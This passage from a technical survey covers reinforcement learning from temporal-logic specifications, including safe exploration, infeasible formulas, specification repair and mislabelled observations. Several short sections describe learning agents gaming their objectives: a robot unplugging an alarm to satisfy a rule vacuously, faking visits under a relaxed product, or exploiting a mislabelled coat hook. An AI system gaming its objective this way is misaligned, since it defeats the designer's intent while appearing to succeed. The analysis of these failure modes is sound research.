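Learning from the average reward is a separate problem, because standard algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Le and colleagues solve a sequence of discounted problems instead. In round *k*, the discount factor is 1 − 1/*k*, the required accuracy is 1/*k*, and the permitted probability of failure is 1/*k*². These failure probabilities have a finite sum (about 1.64), so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. This shows that LTL tasks can be learned in the limit, which was a second open question.

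The agent's experience does not reveal when that round has arrived. In the earlier choice between a safe route of 100 steps and a risky one of 5, the discount factor first passes the threshold of 0.9927 in round 138, but calculating this requires knowing the lengths of the routes and the risk. The rare transition also takes as long to observe as before. With the formula G ¬*q*, an agent that repeats the wrong action in *g* receives a reward of 1 on almost every step until it falls into *q*. Its long-run average reward is correctly 0, but with *p* = 0.0001 this usually cannot be seen from its first 1,000 steps.

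### Time limits and discounted operators

Adding a time limit makes any formula finitary. "Reach the dock within 500 steps" has a PAC algorithm, and for many robots it is closer to what the designer wants than "reach the dock eventually". The designer must choose the limit, however, and a policy that is excellent for 500 steps may be certain to fail later.

Discounted versions of LTL make the time limit random. In geometric LTL, which Littman and others proposed in 2017, each temporal operator expires after a random time. Yang and colleagues give the example F₀.₁ *goal*, which requires the agent to reach the goal before a window closes. The window has a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step, so an agent that reaches the goal on step *t* succeeds with probability about $0.9^t$. This is also the value of a reward of 1 at that step with a discount factor of 0.9.

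Under this formula, the 5-step route that fails half the time has a success probability of about 0.3, and the safe 100-step route has one of about 0.00003. An agent that takes the risky route has learned correctly, because the formula now gives speed more weight than certainty. Similarly, a robot with a one-in-10,000 chance of touching the fire at each step will touch it sooner or later, but it satisfies the discounted version of "never touch the fire" with a probability of about 0.999.

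Perez and colleagues object that discounted LTL has "significantly different semantics". Yang and colleagues leave open whether PAC algorithms exist for tasks in geometric LTL. They conjecture that such algorithms exist for the goal-state and two-discount objectives when the parameters are fixed, but the guarantee would then apply to the discounted objective and might not carry over to the formula.

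### One life without resets

Most of the methods described so far return the agent to a starting state after each episode. Kazemi and colleagues want an agent to learn during a single uninterrupted run. They assume that the agent can get from any state of the world to any other, which rules out pits and one-way doors. They also restrict the formulas to "absolute liveness" properties. If a run satisfies one of these, it still does after any finite beginning is added. F *dock*, G F *dock* and F G *up* qualify because putting "eventually" in front of them does not change their meaning.

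This restriction excludes trap states by assumption. In a deterministic automaton for a satisfiable formula of this kind, every continuation that succeeds from the initial state also succeeds from every reachable state, so no past mistake can make success impossible. The formula G ¬fire does not qualify. Putting "eventually" in front of it gives F G ¬fire, which qualifies but allows the robot to touch the fire any finite number of times. The same change turns the corridor task into the looser formula mentioned earlier, F (key ∧ F door).

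A limit-deterministic automaton can still enter a trap state after a wrong guess, as when the agent declares too early that the pendulum will stay up. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the robot where it is. The program can take this action automatically in trap states. The reset is safe here because the past cannot affect whether the formula holds. It would not be safe for G ¬fire, because it would erase the record of a violation.

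The agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and a penalty for each reset of the automaton. Under these assumptions, the best satisfaction probability is always 0 or 1, so the agent never has to trade a higher rate of acceptance against a risk of permanent failure. The penalty must be large enough to stop the agent from resetting forever, and how large depends on the unknown transition probabilities. The theorem guarantees convergence but gives no bound on how long it takes.

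Suppose a robot has to eventually stay in a lit room permanently, and one of two rooms has a lamp that fails about once in a million steps. After 1,000 steps the rooms look the same, and a robot that then stops learning may keep returning to the one with the faulty lamp. A robot that continues to learn can move to the other room after the first failure and still satisfy F G *lit*. If the formula were G *lit*, which requires light at every step, the first failure would violate it, and moving to the other room could not change that.

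Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with the goal-state and two-discount methods on ten models, without returning the agent to the start. For each method and model, they sampled 200 combinations of settings and trained for 10 million steps with each. On every model, their method succeeded with some combinations, while on many models the older methods succeeded with none. When the researchers allowed the older methods to use episodes and tuned all three methods by hand, none was fastest on every model. On a small frozen lake, the new method took 1 second, the goal-state method 20 and the two-discount method 10, but on a grid with 5,183 product states the new method took 16 seconds and the others about 3.

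The new method differs from the older ones in using an average reward and automaton resets. Without the resets, an agent that makes a wrong guess early in its only run may never be able to correct it, whichever reward it uses. The experiments do not include a discounted method with resets, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from the average reward.

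## Exploring when some moves cannot be undone

An agent learns from a penalty for entering a trap state only after it has entered one, and for a physical robot that may be too late. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) gives a reward of −1 whenever the automaton reaches a trap state, so that the policy also learns from failed episodes. In a Q-table, each failure changes only one entry, so a robot that has fallen off the left side of a bridge still has to learn about the right side, and then about both sides of the next cell.

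### Reading the danger from the automaton

The agent can use the automaton to anticipate failure. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) look for the automaton's "non-accepting sink components". They define one as a set of states that are all reachable from one another, is not part of a larger set with this property, and lacks at least one of the accepting sets.

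Taken literally, this definition also fits q0 in the flag automaton, which is connected to itself and is not accepting, although the robot can leave it by collecting a flag. The definition must also require that no arrow leads out of the component, and then only the trap state q3 qualifies. Hasanbeig and colleagues rely on this condition when they state that the formula cannot be satisfied once the automaton has entered a sink component.

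A robot that can see the labels of nearby cells can look up each label in the automaton. In q0, the label {y} leads to q3, so a cell with a yellow flag is forbidden, but the same cell is harmless in q4.

### Estimating the risk of a move

The method assumes that the agent can read the labels of all cells within a fixed number of steps, called the observation radius, and that it starts with a belief about where its actions lead. This belief may be wrong. In the main experiment, for example, the robot initially believes that every move succeeds, but the floor is slippery.

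The agent first gives each visible cell $x$ the value $u_H(x) = 1$ if the cell is safe and 0 if it is forbidden. It then works backwards through $H$ steps, using its current estimates $P_a$ of the transition probabilities:

$$u_k(x) = \min_{a} \sum_{x'} P_a(x, a, x')\, u_{k+1}(x').$$

The minimum makes the estimate pessimistic, because it assumes that the robot will choose the most dangerous action at every later step. The risk of taking action $a$ now is

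$$U_H(s,a) = 1 - \sum_{s'} P_a(s,a,s')\,u_0(s').$$

Suppose $H$ is 1 and the robot is two cells away from a single forbidden cell. If it believes that moves always succeed, stepping closer has a risk of 1, since the next step could take it into the forbidden cell. Once it has learned that a move succeeds with probability 0.88, the risk falls to 0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 0.77. From an adjacent cell, stepping into the forbidden cell has a risk of about 0.91. The experiment's limit of 0.82 therefore allows the robot to step closer but not to step into the forbidden cell.

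At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It marks the visible cells whose labels would send the automaton from its current state into a sink component.
2. It calculates the risk of every action and discards those at or above the limit.
3. It sorts the remaining actions by risk and keeps only the safest few. On the first visit to a state it keeps just one.
4. Of these, it takes the action with the highest value of $Q(s,a) - r_p\,U_H(s,a)$, where $r_p$ is the reward for reaching an accepting set.
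5. It records where the robot landed, updates its transition estimates and performs an ordinary Q-learning update.

As the agent revisits a state, the algorithm allows more actions there and looks fewer steps ahead. Hasanbeig and colleagues call the set of actions the agent currently treats as safe its "safe padding". They compare its growth to the progress of a trainee helicopter pilot who lifts off briefly, lands, and hovers a little longer each time.

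The estimates can be wrong in two ways. After the robot tries an action once in a cell, the recorded frequency is 1 for the cell where it landed, so one lucky step can make a dangerous action look perfectly safe. The program also judges every visible cell by the current automaton state, so under the rule "after picking up the parcel, stay off the stairs", a robot about to pick up the parcel treats the stairs beside it as safe. Separately, the algorithm has no rule for a state in which every action exceeds the limit.

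### Results on a bridge and in a maze

In the main experiment, a robot on a 20 × 20 grid had to cross a bridge between forbidden cells to reach a target. The robot moved as intended with probability 0.85 and otherwise moved to a random nearby cell. The observation radius was 2. The second experiment used a version of Pacman with more than 80,000 states, where the agent had to collect two tokens without being caught by any of four ghosts.

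| Experiment | Failed episodes without padding | Failed episodes with padding |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, 500 episodes | 36.48% | 0% |
| Pacman, 20,000 episodes | 52.69% | 10.77% |

On the bridge, learning also took fewer episodes (170 instead of 500) because the robot spent its time on parts of the grid from which it could still succeed. Zero failures in 500 episodes is strong evidence of a low failure rate, but is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The researchers chose the risk limit and the radius to suit this bridge, and they advise stricter values where the environment is unknown.

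The Pacman figures are harder to interpret. Hasanbeig and colleagues write that the agent without padding needed 80,000 episodes for its first win, which contradicts its 47% success rate over 20,000 episodes. Even with padding, a ghost caught the agent in about one in nine episodes.

A strict limit can also change the final policy. If the only route to the target requires an action above the limit, the agent never takes that route, however much it learns about the rest of the grid.

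### How sure is the estimate?

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, add a measure of uncertainty. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities and derives from it an average risk $\bar\varrho$ and an approximate variance $\bar V$ for each action. For a chosen confidence level $C$, it allows the action only if

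$$\bar\varrho + \sqrt{\frac{\bar V\,C}{1-C}}$$

is at most the risk limit. With an average risk of 0.05, a variance of 0.0025 and $C = 0.8$, this bound is 0.15. More experience reduces the variance, so the same action may pass a limit of 0.1 later. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest average risk. The risk calculation also assumes that the robot will act as safely as it can afterwards, the reverse of the earlier assumption.

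They tested the method on a bridge where moves succeeded 96% of the time. The agent could see which cells within two steps were unsafe, so there was no automaton. It started with no information about its moves, with a weak belief (as if it had already seen each move succeed 12 times and go to each of the four wrong cells once), or with an accurate belief (96 successes instead of 12). The averages over ten agents were:

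| Starting belief | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| None | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weak | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

A stricter limit did not always make the agent safer. With no starting information and a limit of 0.01, every action near a forbidden cell looked too dangerous, so the agent picked one at random. If that action was "stay" and nothing happened, "stay" then had the lowest estimated risk, so the agent repeated it until it slipped.

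The accurate belief also led to more falls than the weak one at the same limit. An agent with the accurate belief correctly put the chance of slipping into a particular neighbouring cell at 1% and walked along the edge, while an agent with the weak belief put it at 6.25% and kept its distance. The second agent was safer because it overestimated the danger, but this safety did not carry over to a robot that could also move diagonally. With the weak belief and the same limit, that robot crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes and fell 14.5 times.

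*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* also gives the agent a distribution over transition probabilities, but uses it for planning. Before each real action, the agent simulates possible futures and assigns a value of 0 to the rest of a simulated run once the automaton enters a sink component. In a cautious version, if the estimated probability that the chosen action leads directly into a sink component is above a threshold, the agent takes the second-best action instead, without checking that action's risk.

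On a slippery 10 × 10 grid, the cautious agent averaged 18.67 violations in 40 training episodes, compared with 21.51 without the check. This is a 13% reduction, but each figure has a standard deviation of about 2.6, so the benefit is uncertain. A violation ends the episode, so nearly half of the cautious agent's episodes still ended in one.

### A safety value learned from the automaton

A robot with momentum may become unable to stop in time long before it reaches a forbidden region, so looking one or two steps ahead is not enough. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) therefore train a second network to predict how safe the rest of the run will be.

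As in Li and Belta's method, the negated guards on the edges that lead to trap states give the safety condition for each automaton state. The remaining guards on outgoing edges contain the next goals. For the task "reach g1 or g2 while staying out of region u, then reach g3", the result is:

| Automaton state | Stay out of | Go to |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | u | g1 or g2 |
| q1 | nothing | g3 |
| q2 (accepting) | nothing | g3 |

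Once the robot reaches g1 or g2, the automaton moves to q1 and the robot may enter u. The agent learns the effect of its actions from experience, so this method, unlike the barrier function, does not need the robot's equations of motion.

At every step the agent receives a safety signal $c$, the robustness of the current safety condition, for example the agent's distance from the edge of u. The safety value $Q^c(s,a)$ is the expected minimum of this signal over the rest of the run. The agent takes the action with the highest ordinary value among those with $Q^c > 0$, or the action with the highest $Q^c$ if there are none. A more common approach adds up a penalty for each violation, but the designer then has to decide how large a total to allow, whereas the natural limit for the minimum is 0.

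The network learns $Q^c$ from the target

$$y = \gamma_c \min\{c,\; Q^c(s', \pi(s'))\} + (1-\gamma_c)\,c.$$

If the robot is 0.5 outside the region and the next state has a safety value of −0.2, the target with $\gamma_c = 0.98$ is about −0.19, and the agent learns to reject the action. Manganaris and colleagues prove that the values converge to the correct ones in a finite MDP if $\gamma_c$ gradually approaches 1 and the agent keeps updating the value of every action in every state. In the experiments, they had to stop raising $\gamma_c$ at 0.98 to keep learning accurate, which limits how far ahead the agent can recognise danger. Suppose a one-way passage keeps the robot 0.5 outside the region until the last step, which leaves it 0.2 inside. The value is positive from 17 or more steps away, so the agent would accept entering a passage that long.

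Because the constraint applies to an average, it can also permit risky actions. If an action leaves the robot 0.5 clear of the region nine times out of ten and 0.2 inside it otherwise, the expected minimum is 0.43, so the agent treats the action as safe even though it violates the formula in a tenth of the runs.

The agent uses hindsight experience replay to reach distant goals. After a run that missed its goal, the program treats the place where the agent ended up as the goal and rewards the agent for arriving there, so the agent still learns how to reach places when a run fails.

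### Tasks, baselines and a robot arm

Manganaris and colleagues trained three simulated robots: a point that moves in a plane, a quadcopter, and a four-legged robot called Ant. One baseline used reward machines with shaped rewards and ended the episode when the robot entered a trap state. The other, the Logical Options Framework, learned a separate policy for each goal and received a penalty of 1,000 for each unsafe step. The table gives percentage success rates for the point, the quadcopter and Ant, in that order, each based on five training runs.

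| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical options | Reward machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach g1, then g2 | 84, 100, 99 | 99, 99, 91 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Reach both in any order | 99, 93, 99 | 100, 93, 76 | 61, 0, 3 |
| Reach g1, never enter o | 100, 95, 85 | 0, 15, 9 | 4, 3, 4 |
| Stay out of o until g1, then reach g2 | 60, 98, 88 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Visit g1 and g2 for ever, never enter o | 63, 83, 78 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

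Logical options did well except when the task included a forbidden region, which suggests that even a very large penalty did not teach the policies to avoid it. The reward-machine results are weaker evidence about the effect of ending episodes in trap states, because that baseline also mostly failed on the tasks without a forbidden region. For the last task, a run counted as successful if it stayed safe for 1,000 steps and completed at least one loop.

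The point's 60% success rate is an average over five training runs. The standard deviation is 54.8, which is only possible if three runs succeeded in every test and two failed every test. Training can therefore produce a policy that always fails, and the user has to test for this.

Both additions raised the average success rate. Removing hindsight replay lowered it from 91.5% to 12.9% on the first four tasks. Replacing the minimum with a sum of costs lowered it from 75.4% to 4.6% on tasks with a forbidden region, even with the best of four cost limits.

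The researchers also trained a policy for a six-joint arm that had to reach three points in a storage cabinet, in order, without touching the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated tests and then ran on the real arm, in a cabinet whose geometry matched the simulation exactly. They report no success rate for the real arm.

The arm learned in simulation, where collisions are harmless. During training, the agent takes a random action with probability 0.1 regardless of the action's safety value, or about 100 times in an episode of 1,000 steps. The agent also has to commit violations before the safety network can learn to predict them. The method produces a safer policy by the end of training, but Manganaris and colleagues do not report how many violations occurred during training.

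### Adding a sink to guide exploration

A sink state can also help an agent reach an accepting state. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) addresses tasks in which the agent rarely reaches an accepting state by chance and so receives no reward to learn from. It uses the potential-based shaping described earlier to give the agent small rewards for progress through the automaton.

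To calculate the potentials, they treat the automaton as a random process of its own. At first they assume that it moves to each state it can reach in one step, including its current one, with equal probability. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 and discounts the future by γ, while other states give no reward and do not discount. The value $V(b)$ of an automaton state $b$ then satisfies

$$V(b) = R(b) + \Gamma(b)\sum_{b'} K(b,b')\,V(b'),$$

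where $K(b,b')$ is the assumed probability of moving from $b$ to $b'$.

These values are useless if the automaton has no trap state. A random process that can always reach an accepting state will keep visiting accepting states forever, and since waiting carries no penalty, every state has the same value, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The agent then earns a shaping reward of 0 for moving from one non-accepting state to another, whether or not the move brings it closer to acceptance.

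Bagatella and colleagues therefore add a virtual sink with a value of 0 and assume that the automaton can fall into it from any other state. Take the task "visit *a*, then *b*", with states 0, 1 and 2, where state 2 is accepting. From state 0 or 1, the process now stays, advances or falls into the sink with probability 1/3 each, so $V(0) = V(1)/2$ and $V(1) = V(2)/2$. With γ = 0.99, the three values are about 0.5, 1 and 2, and the agent earns a shaping reward of about 0.5 for reaching *a*.

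The program updates the assumed probabilities as it observes real transitions. The automaton never enters the virtual sink, so the estimated probability of entering it shrinks towards 0. But until the agent leaves state 0, the estimated probabilities of advancing and of falling into the sink stay equal, so state 1 keeps twice the value of state 0 and the agent still has a reason to go there.

In the ablation, the agent had to visit a row of 7 × 7 squares in order within 70 steps. Without the virtual sink, it learned no better than Q-learning with no exploration reward. With the sink, it learned faster, and its advantage over other exploration methods grew with the number of squares. The agent must still reach the next automaton state by chance at least occasionally, because the method gives no guidance between transitions.

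The shaping provably preserves the best policy only if that policy keeps returning to accepting states. A run that reaches *a* but never *b* keeps its 0.5, much like an agent that ends an episode in a high-potential state.

If the formula already has a trap state, that state has value 0 and the agent receives a negative shaping reward for entering it. On a task with a forbidden area, violations became less frequent as the policy improved, but the method does not block any action.

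### What the agent has to know beforehand

An agent that knows nothing about an action can find out what it does only by taking it, and the first attempt may be the violation. Preventing every violation therefore requires knowledge from some other source. All the methods below need the automaton or a list of unsafe states, and correct labels. Their other requirements differ:

| Method | Further knowledge needed | Violations during training |
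|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | Equations of motion and smooth safety conditions | None, if the equations are accurate |
| Hasanbeig and colleagues | Labels of nearby cells and a rough belief about the robot's own moves | Rarer |
| Mitta and colleagues | The same, with a measure of confidence in the belief | Rarer, if the belief and the risk limit suit each other |
| Manganaris and colleagues | A numerical safety signal and the positions of the goals | Allowed; the final policy usually avoids them |
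| Bagatella and colleagues | Nothing further | Allowed; they decline as the policy improves |

None of these methods identifies an unmarked pit as dangerous in advance. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses successful and failed runs to learn a reward that discourages the agent from entering such states, but the agent has to get stuck in them first. A dead end reached through a very rare transition may not appear in those runs.

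## Formulas that are impossible, too coarse or wrong

When the environment makes a formula impossible to satisfy, every product state is a dead end, whereas only some were in the examples so far. Suppose a robot has to keep visiting two regions, *a* and *b* (G F *a* ∧ G F *b*), but obstacles surround *b*. Every policy then satisfies the formula with probability 0. If the only reward is for satisfying the formula, a robot that keeps visiting *a* gets no more reward than one that stands still. Kwon and colleagues avoid this for co-safe formulas with adaptive rewards for sub-goals.

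A formula can be impossible to satisfy even when nothing is blocked. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton*, describe an office robot that has to keep visiting six rooms and never enter a seventh. Because its route passes the forbidden room and a tenth of its moves take it to the wrong neighbouring area, a robot that patrols forever will eventually enter that room, even if every other door is open.

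### Choosing what the automaton reads

Cai and colleagues use a relaxed product. Each action has two parts, a move for the robot and a label for the automaton. The automaton changes state as if it had read the chosen label, whatever the true one is. The cost of this, $c_V$, is the smallest number of propositions in the true label that would have to change to allow the same automaton transition. The reward for a step is

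$$R = \Lambda - \beta\, c_V,$$

where Λ is a fixed positive number in accepting states and 0 elsewhere, and the designer chooses the weight β.

For the two regions, take an automaton that alternately waits for *a* and *b*, starting with *a*, and accepts whenever it reads the label it is waiting for. Let each acceptance give a reward of 10, and let β, the penalty for reading a false label, be 4. In the ordinary product, the robot visits *a* once and the automaton then waits for *b* forever. In the relaxed product, the robot can stay at *a* while the automaton reads *a*, which is true and has no penalty, and then *b*, which is false and has a penalty of 4. These two steps give 20 − 4 = 16. If the robot stands in an empty cell instead, both labels are false and the two steps give 20 − 8 = 12. The best policy is therefore to go to *a*, the part of the task that the robot can do.

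The weight β must be chosen carefully, because the same reward applies if *b* is accessible. Suppose *b* is ten steps from *a*. A robot that actually alternates between them gets 10 every ten steps, or 1 per step. A robot that stays at *a* and invents *b* gets (20 − β)/2 per step, which is 8 with β = 4, so it would fake half of a task that it could complete. Real visits earn more only if β is above 18. But if β is above 20 and *b* is blocked, inventing *b* lowers the total reward, and the robot does best to stop after one visit to *a*. Only a β between 18 and 20 works whether or not *b* is blocked. As in the second four-cell grid, the problem arises because the reward depends on how often the automaton accepts.

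Cai and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the best policy satisfies the acceptance condition of the relaxed product. Invented visits also satisfy that condition, and the theorem does not guarantee that the policy has the lowest possible violation cost.

With two of the six rooms in the simulated office closed, the learned policy visited the other four. On a 5 × 5 grid, obstacles appeared with some probability in the cells around one of three bases. The robot visited that base when the risk was low and skipped it when the risk was high. In two tests where it could reach every base, it visited all of them, so it did not fake any visits in those tests. These results are sample trajectories without violation rates, so they do not show how reliable the policies are.

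### When a prohibition has a price

The relaxed product also changes the meaning of "never". When a robot drives over an obstacle, the automaton can read the empty label instead and stay out of its trap state. The robot receives a penalty of β and continues. The cost counts propositions, so all violations of one proposition have the same cost. If the robot has to visit *b* once and can get there by driving through a single obstacle cell, colliding and skipping *b* both have a cost of 1, so the cost does not favour skipping *b*, the harmless choice.

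Cai and colleagues suggest dividing the task between two automata that run in parallel. The first holds the rules that the robot must obey and uses the ordinary product, so its trap states remain traps. The second holds the rest of the task and uses the relaxed product. *Receding Horizon Control Based Online Motion Planning with Partially Infeasible LTL Specifications* (2020) divides the task the same way and assigns an infinite cost to any violation of the first part. However, under a strict rule, the robot in the office would have to give up every room that it can reach only by passing the forbidden one.

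Cai, Mann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, object that adding acceptance rewards and violation costs together guarantees neither satisfaction nor a low violation. Their program decides what to leave out before the agent starts learning:

1. A path planner searches a map for a route that minimises distance plus β times the violation cost. β is very large, so a lower violation takes priority over a shorter route.
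2. The program cuts the route wherever the automaton changes state. Each piece is a short task of reaching one region without hitting anything.
3. The agent learns a separate policy for each piece and gets a reward whenever it comes closer to the end of the piece than before.

The planner considers only moves without collisions, so its plans can leave out a visit but cannot include a collision. It needs a map of the obstacles and regions, but not the robot's equations of motion. In tests with a simulated car and a quadrotor, each with one walled-in goal, the agents learned better than with the weighted sum. The researchers also placed 12 goals at random, 50 times in each environment. Their earlier planner found no plan when obstacles enclosed a goal, while the new one always found a plan that left out as little as possible.

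### Repairing a formula that is too coarse

Some formulas can be satisfied but give the agent too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) uses a world of nine rooms in which the agent has to reach a middle region and then a goal. The agent cannot leave one part of the middle region, which the paper calls a trap state but is a dead end in the terms used here. Any entry into the middle region counts as progress, so the agent may learn to enter at the dead end and then fail to reach the goal.

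Their program, AutoSpec, takes tasks in a language called SpectRL, which combines "reach this region" and "stay inside that one" in sequences and alternatives. Each task corresponds to a graph. The nodes are regions, and each edge is a small task of getting from one region to another without leaving a safe set. The agent learns a policy for every edge. If an edge's success rate is below a threshold, AutoSpec samples runs and tries four repairs in turn:

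1. Shrink the target region to the part that the runs reached, and remove from the safe set the places where runs went wrong.
2. Add a waypoint around the midpoints of the successful runs.
3. Shrink the starting region to the side where runs tended to succeed.
4. Allow a detour through another region that already has an edge to the target.

The third repair removes the dead end from the middle region. The policy for the previous edge then has to bring the agent to the rest of that region.

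Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying the repaired formula also satisfies the original. For example, a detour from the middle region to the goal still connects the two, and the repair keeps the original safe set. The converse is false, because a run that ends in a part of the goal region that AutoSpec has removed satisfies only the original formula. A repair can therefore lower the highest achievable satisfaction probability but never raise it, and it helps by making a good policy easier to learn.

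They built a separate nine-room test for each kind of fault:

| Fault | Repair | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is in a blocked room | Smaller target region | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route uses a dangerous passage | Smaller safe set | 30% | 75% |
| The route crosses many rooms | Waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is out of reach from some starting points | Smaller starting region | 40% | 80% |

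These tests show that each repair works on the fault it was designed for. In a harder test on five random layouts of 100 rooms, the success rate rose from about 20% to 50% or 60% (Ambadkar and colleagues give both figures), and average training time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. The threshold was 0.99, so the program must have kept repairs that fell short of it, although the published algorithm discards such repairs.

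AutoSpec needs some successful runs to repair an edge. In a 100-room world, a learning algorithm that trained on all the edges at once had no successful runs on several of them, so AutoSpec could not repair those edges. One cannot tell from failed runs alone whether an edge is impossible or merely hard.

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) keeps the formula but makes the labels finer by giving each proposition a value between 0 and 1, such as how close the robot is to the dock. The reward at each step is the degree to which the formula holds so far. Once the agent breaks a safety rule, the reward stays at a fixed value of zero or less for the rest of the episode. Agents did at least as well with these rewards as with true-or-false ones. Like the robustness rewards of Li and Belta, these rewards help only where the designer can quantify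 progress.

### The silent alarm

A formula may be possible to satisfy and easy to learn from but still express the wrong task. For example, the automaton for the rule "whenever the alarm sounds, respond within ten steps" has an accepting state in which no alarm is pending, a series of states for counting the steps since an alarm, and a trap state for a late response. If the robot responds in time to 99% of alarms, its probability of getting through 100 alarms without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and its probability of getting through an endless series is 0.

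If the robot can unplug the alarm before it first sounds, it can satisfy the formula with probability 1. This is called vacuous satisfaction, because the formula is an "if" statement that is true only because its condition never occurs. An agent that maximises the satisfaction probability will learn to unplug the alarm, and a model checker will confirm that its policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. The trap state adds to the incentive, since every alarm is another chance to enter it.

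A rule against unplugging the alarm prevents only one way of silencing it, and the robot might cover the smoke detector instead. Adding G F *alarm* would be worse, because the robot could then satisfy the formula by setting off the alarm itself. A designer can make the alarm independent of the robot's actions during training, or count how often it sounds under the trained policy. If the alarm used to sound every day but never sounds under that policy, the satisfaction probability is little evidence of how the robot responds to it.

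### A coat hook that looks like a key

The labels may also be wrong even when the formula is right. Suppose that, in the corridor task, a brass coat hook hangs in the cell before the door, and the camera software always labels it as the key. An agent that walks straight from the middle cell to the door passes the hook, so the automaton accepts after two steps. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and γ = 0.9, this route has a return of 0.9, while fetching the real key takes six steps and has a return of 0.59, so the agent learns to go to the door without the key. Software that is right in 99% of images can cause this failure if all its mistakes occur in one place the agent can reach.

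Random mistakes cause a different problem when they lead to a trap state. If the software wrongly reports a yellow flag in 1% of steps, a robot that correctly collects both flags in 20 steps still has an 18% chance of entering the trap state.

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), the agent learns the labels from labelled trajectories, then runs a reward machine on its own labels to compute its reward. The researchers judged the policies by the true labels, which is necessary because the coat hook would count as a success under the agent's own labels.

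### Reward machines written by language models

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) automates both writing the automaton and programming the labels, so neither needs a person. A large language model reads a description of the task, lists the propositions and writes the reward machine. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, then determines which propositions hold in each image. In grid navigation, robotic manipulation and 3D object collection, agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents trained with earlier rewards based on vision-language models.

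Because the labels can be wrong, the program keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine instead of a single current state. For each proposition it uses two error rates, which the researchers estimate by comparing the model's labels with correct ones on sample trajectories. Suppose the model reports the key in 90% of the images where the agent is at the key and in 5% of the others, and the agent is at the key in 2% of steps. After one report, the probability that the agent has the key is

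$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.27.$$

If the machine gives a reward of 1 for fetching the key, the agent receives 0.27 at this point, and more if later reports raise the probability. The program also uses physical constraints that the language model builds into the machine. For example, if a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false report of an open drawer cannot by itself complete the task.

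This protects the agent from occasional mistakes. The calculation treats errors at different steps as independent, but the coat hook produces the same error every time. After ten reports in a row, the calculated probability that the agent has the key rises to about 96%, even if the agent has only stood in front of the hook. Another problem is that the error rates come from trajectories recorded before training, which may rarely visit the places the trained agent goes.

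### Asking which formula was meant

Someone who cannot write a formula may still recognise acceptable behaviour. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, list all formulas up to a certain size that are consistent with the examples labelled so far. Their program takes the smallest as its hypothesis, picks another formula and constructs a sequence of events that one accepts and the other rejects. The user says whether that sequence is acceptable, and the program deletes every formula that classifies it differently from the user.

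In one example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next. At one stage, the program's hypothesis is that every pickup is followed by a delivery at some later step. The program shows the user the sequence "pickup, pickup, delivery", which the hypothesis allows. The user rejects it, so the hypothesis is wrong. The program found the intended formula after 16 such queries with a hint in ordinary language, and after 20 without the hint.

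In tests on 36 formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates, the program identified every formula when it compared its hypothesis with all rivals. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more questions, or 2.5 when it asked only about sequences possible in a given environment. Another program simulated the user and answered according to the intended formula. People sometimes answer wrongly, and a single wrong answer would permanently eliminate the intended formula.

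The robot in this example could satisfy its formula by never picking anything up. A user who wants deliveries would reject a sequence in which nothing happens, but only if the program presents one. Roy and Huang also offer a PAC guarantee that the final formula rarely misjudges sequences drawn from a chosen distribution, but a trained agent's behaviour does not come from that distribution. Even if the formula misjudges only one sequence in a thousand, the agent may learn to produce that one.

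### What the automaton's table shows

A designer can check a compiled automaton before training, whether a person or a language model wrote the task. If the formula contradicts itself, the initial state is a trap state, which a graph search detects immediately. A missing condition shows up as an unexpected arrow. In the strict version of the corridor task, the label {door} leads from the first state to the trap state, whereas in the looser F (key ∧ F door) it leads back to the first state. The alarm automaton stays in its accepting state while it reads the empty label, so it accepts a run in which nothing ever happens. That is correct for "never touch the fire" but probably a mistake for a delivery robot. Graph search can't determine which behavior was intended, so someone who knows the purpose of the task has to read the table.

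The automaton's transition table contains no information about walls, dead ends or the robot's ability to unplug an alarm, and it does not show whether a label is true. When the camera software reports {key} at the coat hook, the automaton moves from q0 to q1 whether or not a key is there.

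## One policy for many formulas

Each agent so far learned a policy for a single formula. If the flag robot's owner swapped the blue flag for a green one, the robot would have to start learning again. Some researchers therefore train one policy on many tasks and then give it formulas that never came up in training.

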